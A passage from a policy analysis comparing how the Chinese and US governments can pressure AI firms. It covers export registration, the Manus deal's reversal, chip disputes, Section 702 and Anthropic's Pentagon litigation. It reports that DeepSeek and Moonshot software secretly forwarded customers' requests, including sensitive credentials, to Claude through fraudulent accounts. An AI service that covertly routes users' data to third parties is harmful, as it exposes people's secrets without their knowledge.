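| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

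The draft rules would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ordinary licence would mainly affect deals such as a Dubai bank buying a closed Chinese model to run on its own servers. The bank could use the same model through an API without Beijing's approval, but its queries would then go to the developer. The draft therefore makes closed models easier to sell in the way that gives the Chinese firm its customers' data. Nothing in the ministry's explanation suggests that this was the aim, and exempting open-source releases has the opposite effect, because customers can run those models without sending data to the developer.

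Spokespeople and state media present the controls as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, said the controls would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. The official concern about malicious software is credible, since AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks.

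### Registration, or permission?

One part of the policy took effect immediately. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, requires firms to register before they export any of the 40 technologies, and to register exports already under way. They must register if they sell the technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. On the form, firms must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. They have to work out for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

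The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December 2026, and registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither firm immediately replied to questions from Reuters, and The Next Web could not verify the post. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration can't have been what let the firm operate internationally.

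The announcement asks firms to submit information and does not mention approval, yet the post from a state-affiliated account says two firms have received rights. If the firms understand it the same way, the requirement to inform the ministry already works as a requirement to ask its permission. An automatic licence could change in a similar way. It burdens firms very little today, but they still have to file, and officials could later make the licence less automatic without building a new system.

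### Why a firm might comply before anyone asks

Suppose DeepSeek is about to publish a large new model. It has to file the release with the commerce ministry, it wants approval for another order of Nvidia chips, and several of its engineers hope to attend a conference in Vancouver. An official from another agency then suggests that the model say less about unemployment. The official doesn't have to mention the chips, though a few months' delay to them would hurt DeepSeek far more than any fine. A sensible founder might even remove the answers about unemployment without being asked.

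This mechanism is plausible and would explain how a state could direct firms while issuing few orders. It is also very hard to test, because a firm that correctly guesses what officials want leaves no record of pressure, and because firms have commercial reasons for many of the same choices. For example, DeepSeek might use Huawei chips to please Beijing, or because it can't get enough Nvidia chips.

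The firms with the most state money don't seem to be the most obedient on political content. In Quelle and colleagues' test, the GLM model from state-backed Z.ai held back far less on claims critical of China than the models of DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose known investors are mostly private. Three firms and one task are too few to settle the question, but the result is some evidence against treating a state shareholder as a sign of political control over a firm's models.

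The levers also differ in what they can achieve. Travel limits help keep people and know-how in China, and export licences help keep technology there. Neither is well suited to checking a model's answers to a user in Brazil. In most documented cases, officials have used these levers to influence business decisions, such as which chips to buy and where to sell. There is no evidence that they have used them to obtain foreigners' data or tamper with models.

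### Officials who want different things

Firms also have to work out which officials to please. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) found that authority over large energy projects was so divided among ministries and provinces that little happened until they struck a bargain. AI policy has some of the same divisions. Model developers want the best chips available, but officials responsible for the chip industry want them to buy Chinese ones. The commerce ministry defends Chinese firms against American accusations of copying, while the CAC has investigated two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, for sending users' requests to Claude.

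Local governments have their own aims. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Z.ai in the same month, presumably hoping for jobs, tax revenue and prestige. A firm that three cities are competing for can bargain with each. President Xi Jinping complained about such duplication in July 2025, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. MERICS, a German research institute on China, had warned in 2023 that state-backed projects to pool scarce computing power could become fragmented and wasteful without better coordination.

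The export draft suggests that firms can also influence policy. In July officials discussed limiting foreign downloads, but in October they proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry says it listened to major companies before publishing the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated account, that some of the AI controls had changed after the first draft and that the result reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account has an interest in making the process look responsive, but officials' plans did move in the direction the firms would have wanted.

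Officials may not have a settled method for choosing what to control either. The consultancy Trivium, in a recap published by Sinica, describes a pilot study in which Chinese researchers identified 63 technologies for possible future export limits. Their framework had three tests: whether a control is necessary, whether it is feasible, and what it would cost China. Because they lacked the time and data to assess the cost or whether foreign buyers could find substitutes, their list is far from a plan for new controls.

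Divided authority doesn't always protect a firm. If the commerce ministry, the planners and the internet regulator can each delay something the firm needs, it has to satisfy all of them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulators often leave technology firms alone while the leadership's wishes are unclear, then rush to punish them once it signals a crackdown. A firm can't assume that regulators will keep tolerating what it does, because the agencies may stop disagreeing at short notice.

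How much a firm can bargain with the state also depends on the subject. A firm can usually find some part of the government that shares its interests on chips and open weights, but it would struggle to find an agency willing to defend a chatbot that talks freely about Tiananmen.

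## How far can Chinese AI firms depart from what the state wants?

Chinese technology firms have often acted first and dealt with officials later, sometimes profitably, but examples of firms refusing an official order outright are much harder to find. A firm that acts freely until officials notice may still be unable to refuse their orders, so such independence does not show that a firm is less exposed to state direction.

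### Users' secrets go to Claude

The most telling case came out of the copying campaigns, when Anthropic reported on 10 September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's software searched incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then sent some of those requests to Claude.

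Other customers besides the likely military user and the police contractors also exposed sensitive information. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese firms. An employee of a Chinese technology company exposed the specifications and strategic goals of its flagship AI programme. DeepSeek also forwarded login details for a Russian government database, from a technician handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic thinks the customers probably didn't know their data was being forwarded, but says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told them.

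Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating both firms. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) quotes one of the reporters, Jing Yang, who wrote that the CAC had summoned all seven firms in Anthropic's report but "quickly zeroed in" on these two because of the examples in the report. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), officials went to both firms' offices and questioned executives and staff. The officials feared that military, police and company data had reached the Americans. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI firms began checking their own systems.

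On 22 September the inquiry was still open, the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither firm had commented publicly. No outcome appears to have become public by early December. The inquiry doesn't seem to have done DeepSeek much harm so far. Within about a month the firm had reportedly completed its export registration and raised $15 billion.

The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests, because Anthropic is the only source for the forwarding and every account of the inquiry relies on The Information's anonymous sources. The CAC's interest somewhat supports Anthropic's account, but a careful regulator would look into a charge this serious even if it doubted the charge was true.

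If Anthropic is right, two of China's best-known AI firms sent sensitive state material to an American company, which Chinese security officials would strongly oppose. The firms were probably careless rather than defiant. DeepSeek's software sorted requests by coding tool, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone checked for sensitive customers first. But the incident is hard to reconcile with close state supervision of how these firms handle users' data, especially since officials seem to have learned about the problem from a public report by an American competitor.

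Stan points out that a summons from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is not a court proceeding and that the regulator doesn't need a court to act. The CAC licenses AI services and can order firms to withdraw them, so a firm that wants to keep its chatbot online can hardly ignore a summons. Regulators elsewhere also act without going to court first, as Italy's did when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek could challenge that order before an independent Italian judge, and it has no comparable protection against the CAC.

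The CAC's choice of firms also suggests that it cared far more about Chinese secrets than about copying or foreigners' privacy. It did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic blamed that company for by far the largest copying campaign. Nor did it focus on Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of feeding Claude conversations that contained hundreds of users' names, contact details and other sensitive data. Much of that traffic came through services popular in the United States and Europe.

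The state has openly sided with the firms on copying. After a White House official in July accused Moonshot of copying, the commerce ministry called the American position "AI hegemonism" and promised countermeasures if Washington imposed restrictions, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. A Chinese firm that copies Claude therefore runs little risk at home, unless it leaks Chinese secrets in the process.

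### Manus tries to leave

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching and writing a report. Its Chinese founders launched the agent in March 2025 and moved the company's base to Singapore within months. In late December Meta, the owner of Facebook, completed its purchase of the firm for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

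Manus's founders stood to gain a fortune and a partner with billions of users by selling to Meta, but Chinese officials wanted to keep the technology and the people who had built it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta tried to end Manus's ties to China, saying that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in the country.

It didn't work. On 8 January the commerce ministry said it would assess the deal. In March the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). Then on 27 April the state planning agency, the NDRC, banned foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

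Meta insisted that it had complied with the law but prepared to undo its purchase of Manus. Beijing had set a deadline and wanted Manus's Chinese assets returned to their earlier condition, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the two companies had separated their operations by 11 June, but nobody had settled how to reverse the sale after investors had received their money. A week later, Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report that Manus's early Chinese backers planned to pay Meta back its $2 billion.

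This is the clearest defeat for a firm among these cases. It is also the best documented, because the NDRC published its order. The American law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company. O'Melveny reads the order to mean that moving a company's legal seat abroad won't protect it if its founders, research or core technology still have ties to mainland China. Donald Clarke had wondered what legal authority China has over the sale of a company registered in the Cayman Islands, such as ByteDance. Officials had a more practical hold over Manus, because two of its founders were in China and could not leave.

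Other firms are also affected. China has since adopted tougher rules on outbound investment, which The Next Web says give regulators more ways to block AI deals wherever the company is incorporated. In *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul*, Yang and Osawa report that Moonshot and the driverless-car company DeepRoute.ai, both partly incorporated overseas, were considering incorporating in China instead. They link this to signals from China's securities regulator about which share listings it would approve. If Moonshot goes ahead, it will have fewer legal ties outside China and probably less room to bargain.

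Chinese officials wouldn't let Meta keep Manus, even though Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude. They would be very unlikely to let a foreign buyer acquire DeepSeek, which trains its own models.

### The chips firms wanted

The conflict over chips has no such clear winner. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his firm's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. But officials wanted AI firms to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, so that the industry would depend less on the United States.

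The government's demands grew firmer in late 2025. Reuters reported that November that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. In the same month the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, where they could rent Nvidia chips. Renting abroad got round American export controls and also put some of the firms' most important work outside the scope of Beijing's guidance on which chips to install in China.

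DeepSeek may have gone to greater lengths. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that the firm was developing a model on Blackwell chips, an advanced Nvidia line that Washington doesn't allow China to buy. Unnamed sources said that the chips first went into data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and that after the equipment passed inspection there, it was taken apart and shipped to China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such a scheme. LatestLY's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Mass Data Harvesting* reports that in February 2026 American officials also said DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

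Smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell chips would break American law, and neither report describes DeepSeek defying a Chinese order. But the reports suggest that DeepSeek badly wanted Nvidia chips while Chinese officials were promoting Huawei's.

The firms and officials have compromised. The firms kept the Nvidia hardware that worked best for training their models, while officials secured some work for Chinese chipmakers and a say over each large order. DeepSeek also had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

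DeepSeek may also have suffered a funding setback. OECD's *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026) reports that the firm abruptly halted a funding round after a leak of Liang's remarks about acquiring American chips, which drew scrutiny from regulators in both countries. This is a machine-written summary of news reports, so its details should be treated with caution. If investors did lose confidence, they had regained it by October.

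### Bargaining over the export list

Firms fared better with the export rules. Officials had discussed limits on foreign downloads in July, but the October draft instead provided for automatic licences for open-source releases. Strict limits would have hurt developers that had won their foreign users by publishing model weights.

Firms have so far kept most of what they wanted, at the price of registering their exports.

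It is uncertain how much of this was the firms' doing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that the two lawyers who said the draft reflected companies' concerns, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of Beijing Dacheng Law Offices, were speaking to a state-affiliated account. Officials also had their own reasons to relent, since open models win China goodwill and influence abroad. Firms that argue their case in a consultation are using a channel that officials chose to open, and bargaining with the state in this way is much safer than disobeying it.

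### What managers remember

Chinese technology executives will remember what happened to Ant, the payments and lending firm affiliated with Alibaba. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised Chinese financial regulation and said the country's banks had a pawnshop mentality. Regulators summoned him days later. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

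The ride-hailing company Didi is a closer parallel for AI firms, because its dispute was with the CAC and involved data. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested that Didi delay its New York listing and check its network security. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a security review, and soon afterwards it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the CAC fined it just over 8 billion yuan.

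Didi's case is among the most direct evidence on whether a Chinese firm can refuse officials. The company had received a suggestion, not an order, and it lost far more than the fine by ignoring it. Regulators had real grounds for concern about both Ant's lending and Didi's data, so the penalties weren't simply revenge. But a manager at Moonshot who gets a quiet suggestion from the same regulator can see that ignoring it is dangerous without knowing the regulator's exact motives.

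Falling out with the state isn't always permanent. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting between President Xi and leading entrepreneurs, as did Liang. Officials had come to want more from private technology firms, and founders can probably get away with more when the state needs them.

### Where firms have room

The cases suggest that a firm's freedom varies a great deal with the decision:

| Decision | Room to depart from officials' wishes | Best evidence |
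|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Wide | DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training |
| Prices | Wide so far | Officials let AI firms fight a price war in 2024 |
| Publishing weights | Fairly wide | The draft export rules offer automatic licences |
| Selling services abroad | Fairly wide | The draft leaves apps and APIs outside export licensing |
| Political content in China | Very little | Firms need to pass political tests before launch |
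| Security inquiries | Very little | The CAC called in seven firms at once |
| Selling the company to foreigners | Almost none, for sensitive technology | Beijing undid the Manus deal after completion |

The state has given prices the least attention. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, its competitors lowered their prices too, and Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%. Officials don't seem to have interfered, perhaps because cheap AI suits their plans for industry. But in 2025 regulators summoned food-delivery platforms, including Alibaba's, over their price war, so AI firms can't assume that regulators will stay out of their pricing.

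Firms have the most freedom where the state benefits from their success or where its agencies disagree. Cheap models, popular open releases and foreign sales all help China compete with the United States. Officials gain nothing comparable from a chatbot that helps people organise protests or from the sale of a promising start-up to Meta.

The same decision can also carry different risks at home and abroad. In Quelle and colleagues' tests, Z.ai's GLM model wrote about Chinese repression for English-speaking users, apparently without any penalty for the firm. If the firm offered the same answers in a Chinese app, the state would respond immediately. A firm may therefore have some choice over the political restrictions it applies for foreign customers, even though it has almost none over what it offers at home.

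Chinese AI firms could lose some of this freedom if officials change the rules. A firm that publishes weights abroad this year under an automatic licence has no right to do so next year if the ministry changes its list, and it has no realistic way to challenge the change in court. It can use its own judgement in planning research, but its business plans have to allow for what officials may decide later.

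### The cases nobody hears about

All of this evidence has a serious selection problem. If a police officer asks an AI firm for a user's conversations and the firm hands them over, neither side has a reason to announce it. If the firm's lawyers persuade the officer to drop the request, the firm won't announce that either, because embarrassing the police would make the next request harder to resist.

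Suppose officials asked DeepSeek for 100 users' records in a year. The public information would be the same whether the firm supplied all of them or persuaded officials to drop 40.

The known cases became public for unusual reasons. Anthropic had an interest in exposing its competitors and had evidence from its own logs to publish. Meta's purchase of Manus was too prominent to reverse quietly. People who had a stake in the chip disputes spoke to reporters. Nearly every case involves an American company, American technology or a foreign market, and outsiders know much less about a Chinese firm's routine dealings with the police in its own city.

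None of these cases includes a record of a firm either refusing or complying with a demand for users' data. They show that firms clearly have some independence in business decisions, but they provide almost no evidence about state access to data, which is what critics fear most. DeepSeek's success in keeping its Nvidia chips does not show that it could also protect a foreign user's conversations from the Ministry of State Security.

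Stock market listings may make firms a little more open. Z.ai is already listed in Hong Kong, where companies have to disclose regulatory action that could materially affect the business. A CAC inquiry that threatened a popular chatbot might qualify, but a demand for one lawyer's chat history almost certainly wouldn't.

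## Are foreign rivals less exposed to their own governments?

An American AI firm can publicly refuse its government, sue it and keep doing business during the case, as Anthropic did in 2026. On that evidence, American firms are less exposed to state direction than Chinese ones. The gap is much narrower for foreigners' data, because American agencies can also collect it in secret, and American law reserves its strongest protections for people in the United States.

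### What American officials can demand

The power that matters most to foreigners is Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies don't need evidence of a crime or a warrant for each person. They only have to expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which the law defines broadly enough to include information that bears on American foreign policy. The government reported about 292,000 targets in 2024.

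The law covers companies that store or process their customers' data, though it doesn't mention chatbots. In 2024 Congress extended it to most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that they fall outside it.

By mid-June 2026 Section 702 was about to expire. Tucker (2026) reported that attempts to extend it temporarily had failed, with opposition from both parties (*A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*). A lapse wouldn't necessarily stop the surveillance at once, because a court approves the programme a year at a time and an existing approval can outlast the statute. CBS News reported disagreement about what a lapse would mean in practice (*A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*).

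Criminal investigators have to meet a higher standard. To read someone's chats, they need a search warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause to believe the chats contain evidence of a crime. They can get basic account details with a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse investigation.

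The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. American law is therefore clearer on this than Chinese law, whose reach over data held overseas is disputed. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

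The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records without a judge's approval. It can't use these letters to get the content of messages. The letters usually come with a gag order that bars the company from telling the customer or anyone else about the demand.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which covers products rather than data, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others. Violators can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. No court has decided whether the president could use the Act to make a developer retrain a model or drop limits on the military's use of that model.

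### Who the checks protect

A special court supervises Section 702, but it mostly meets in secret and hears mainly from the government. It reviews the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures, but does not approve each target. The court does provide some check, though. In an opinion released in 2023, it found that the FBI had misused the collected data more than 278,000 times.

Most of those violations concerned searches for Americans. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, generally does not cover foreigners abroad, and the main reform under debate would not change that. Guariglia (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *The 702 Ultimatum*, argued that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law expire. In this debate, a warrant requirement means requiring a warrant to search the data for Americans'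 messages.

Europeans have slightly more protection. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because it found that American surveillance law didn't protect Europeans adequately. Since 2023, people in the EU, Britain and a few other countries have gained the right to take complaints to a special review court in Washington. The court tells everyone who complains the same thing, that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so they never learn whether anyone read their messages. A lower EU court upheld the current agreement in September 2025.

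An independent board that helps oversee American surveillance has been weaker since January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members and left it without a quorum. The review court still operates, but much of the system that protects Europeans depends on presidential orders, which a president can withdraw.

### What the published figures leave out

American AI firms publish some figures on government demands, which China's main AI firms do not appear to do. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported 119 government requests for account information, 26 for the content of chats and one emergency request. The service had roughly half a billion weekly users at the time, so these figures are useful evidence that ordinary police demands were rare, although one request can cover several accounts.

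The figures are much less informative about intelligence agencies. Companies are allowed to report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249, so a firm that received none looks the same as one that received 200. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers in 2014 and eventually lost.

Some of what outsiders know about secret government demands comes from leaks and long legal fights. Yahoo, which gave Chinese investigators information about the journalist Shi Tao in 2004, challenged an American surveillance order a few years later. The US government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost in a secret court in 2008. The public learned the details only in 2014. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, received a national security letter in 2004 and took 11 years to win the right to describe it fully.

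### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent test of whether an American AI firm can refuse its government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

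In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

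On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly two days later.

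On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the senior official whose memo justified it, had called Anthropic a hostile party running a "black box". The morning after the designation, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and the company estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

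The Pentagon had a serious concern, because armed forces need to know that their equipment will work. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, makes the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

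That would be a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Lawfare, an American legal affairs site, made a similar distinction early in the dispute, accepting some of the government's concerns about Claude's reliability but arguing that the designation went beyond the law.

### Two courts disagree

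Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. The government offered no evidence that the company could change a deployed model or turn it off. Officials also had not behaved as though they feared sabotage, since several agencies were soon discussing or using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

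Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin also made clear that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one against Anthropic.

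The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority decided that no bad motive was necessary, and Bot Mutiny quotes its ruling that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

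The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive attacks, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that the ruling could let officials coerce contractors. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, but its worry follows from the majority's reasoning. Every developer shapes its models through training, so any supplier that insists on usage limits could face the same designation.

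For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Judge Lin's ruling remains in force against the wider measures. The two rulings conflict over whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech. They don't directly contradict each other on procurement law, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early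 December.

### What refusing cost, and what it proves

Didi ignored a suggestion from China's internet regulator and soon lost its place in the app stores. Anthropic, by contrast, kept selling Claude to the public, and its executives kept criticising the US government. It won a court order against the defense secretary within three weeks of suing. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting it. Alibaba's engineers seem very unlikely to do the same for DeepSeek in a case against a Chinese ministry.

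Still, the dispute shows that the US government can penalize a company for refusing its demands. The appeals court has upheld one of the penalties, and Judge Lin found that officials had broken the law to make an example of the company. Smaller firms might not be able to afford the lawyers or the lost customers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and those vendors now know they could be penalized for raising them.

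Anthropic's refusal to change a contract also doesn't show how it or any other AI firm responds to secret demands for users' data. Apple faced a closer case in 2016, when it publicly refused to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI withdrew its request after someone else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the FBI could have forced Apple to comply.

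### Pressure on content and business

The American government has no general power to tell a chatbot what to say about politics, but it can set conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. Guidance in December 2025 told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

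An American developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the order, whereas a Chinese developer must meet political requirements before launching a mass-market chatbot. But training separate models for different customers is expensive in America too, so a firm that wants federal contracts may adjust the model that everyone uses. Officials also have wide discretion over what counts as neutral.

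The US government has also become more willing to bargain over business decisions. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, two weeks after Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign. The same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Both deals involved chip companies, but AI developers depend on federal contracts, chips and permission to build data centres.

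On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

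These commitments cover how the firms manage safety. They don't require the firms to hand over users' data or change their models' political answers, and they may be good policy. But "voluntary" means less when one of the six firms, Anthropic, is still in court over the consequences of refusing the same government seven months earlier.

Limits on who may use the best American models are similarly informal. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. China's draft export rules are at least written down, so a foreign customer can look them up.

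### China and the United States compared

| Test | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Broad duties to help the police and intelligence agencies; disputed reach over data held abroad | Section 702, if in force, for foreigners' messages; explicit reach over data held abroad; production orders in the name of defence |
| Checks | No outside approval for data demands; courts unlikely to stop the state | Judges approve warrants and the general rules for Section 702; FBI letters need no judge; weak protection for foreigners |
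| Known use | Almost nothing about data demands; no published counts from the main AI firms | Counts of ordinary requests; only broad ranges for security demands; some abuses exposed by courts and leaks |
| Room to say no | Some bargaining over business; no recorded refusal of a data demand | Open refusals by Apple and Anthropic; a secret challenge that Yahoo lost; retaliation against Anthropic |

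The best argument that the two systems differ in kind is that American officials can lose in court and in Congress. A judge ordered the defense secretary to stop punishing Anthropic, and the government had to explain itself in public documents. Reporters and rival firms' employees could take Anthropic's side without asking permission. Intelligence agencies need Congress to renew Section 702, and attempts to extend it failed in June 2026. This does not guarantee that a firm will win, but it gives officials reason to expect that an improper demand may become public and fail.

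Good evidence also supports the view that the difference is only one of degree. The American and Chinese governments both collect foreigners' data in secret, and both can gag the companies that supply it. Officials in Washington threatened Anthropic with prosecution and tried to cut it off from its customers, much as Chinese regulators have used their power over one matter to win a dispute about another. The appeals ruling would make this kind of pressure easier if it stands. American courts also work slowly, and a start-up with six months of cash could go bankrupt before it won its case.

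The first argument is more convincing for control of a model's output and for business decisions, because in those cases firms usually know what officials want and can fight it publicly. It is weaker for secret demands, which Yahoo fought without its users knowing. But Yahoo could still go to court, and the case file eventually became public.

Differences in openness also distort the comparison. Outsiders know about the FBI's 278,000 violations because the government released a court opinion that recorded them. China publishes nothing similar about its security services, so a count of known abuses would make the American system look worse for disclosing its own.

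### A user who votes in neither country

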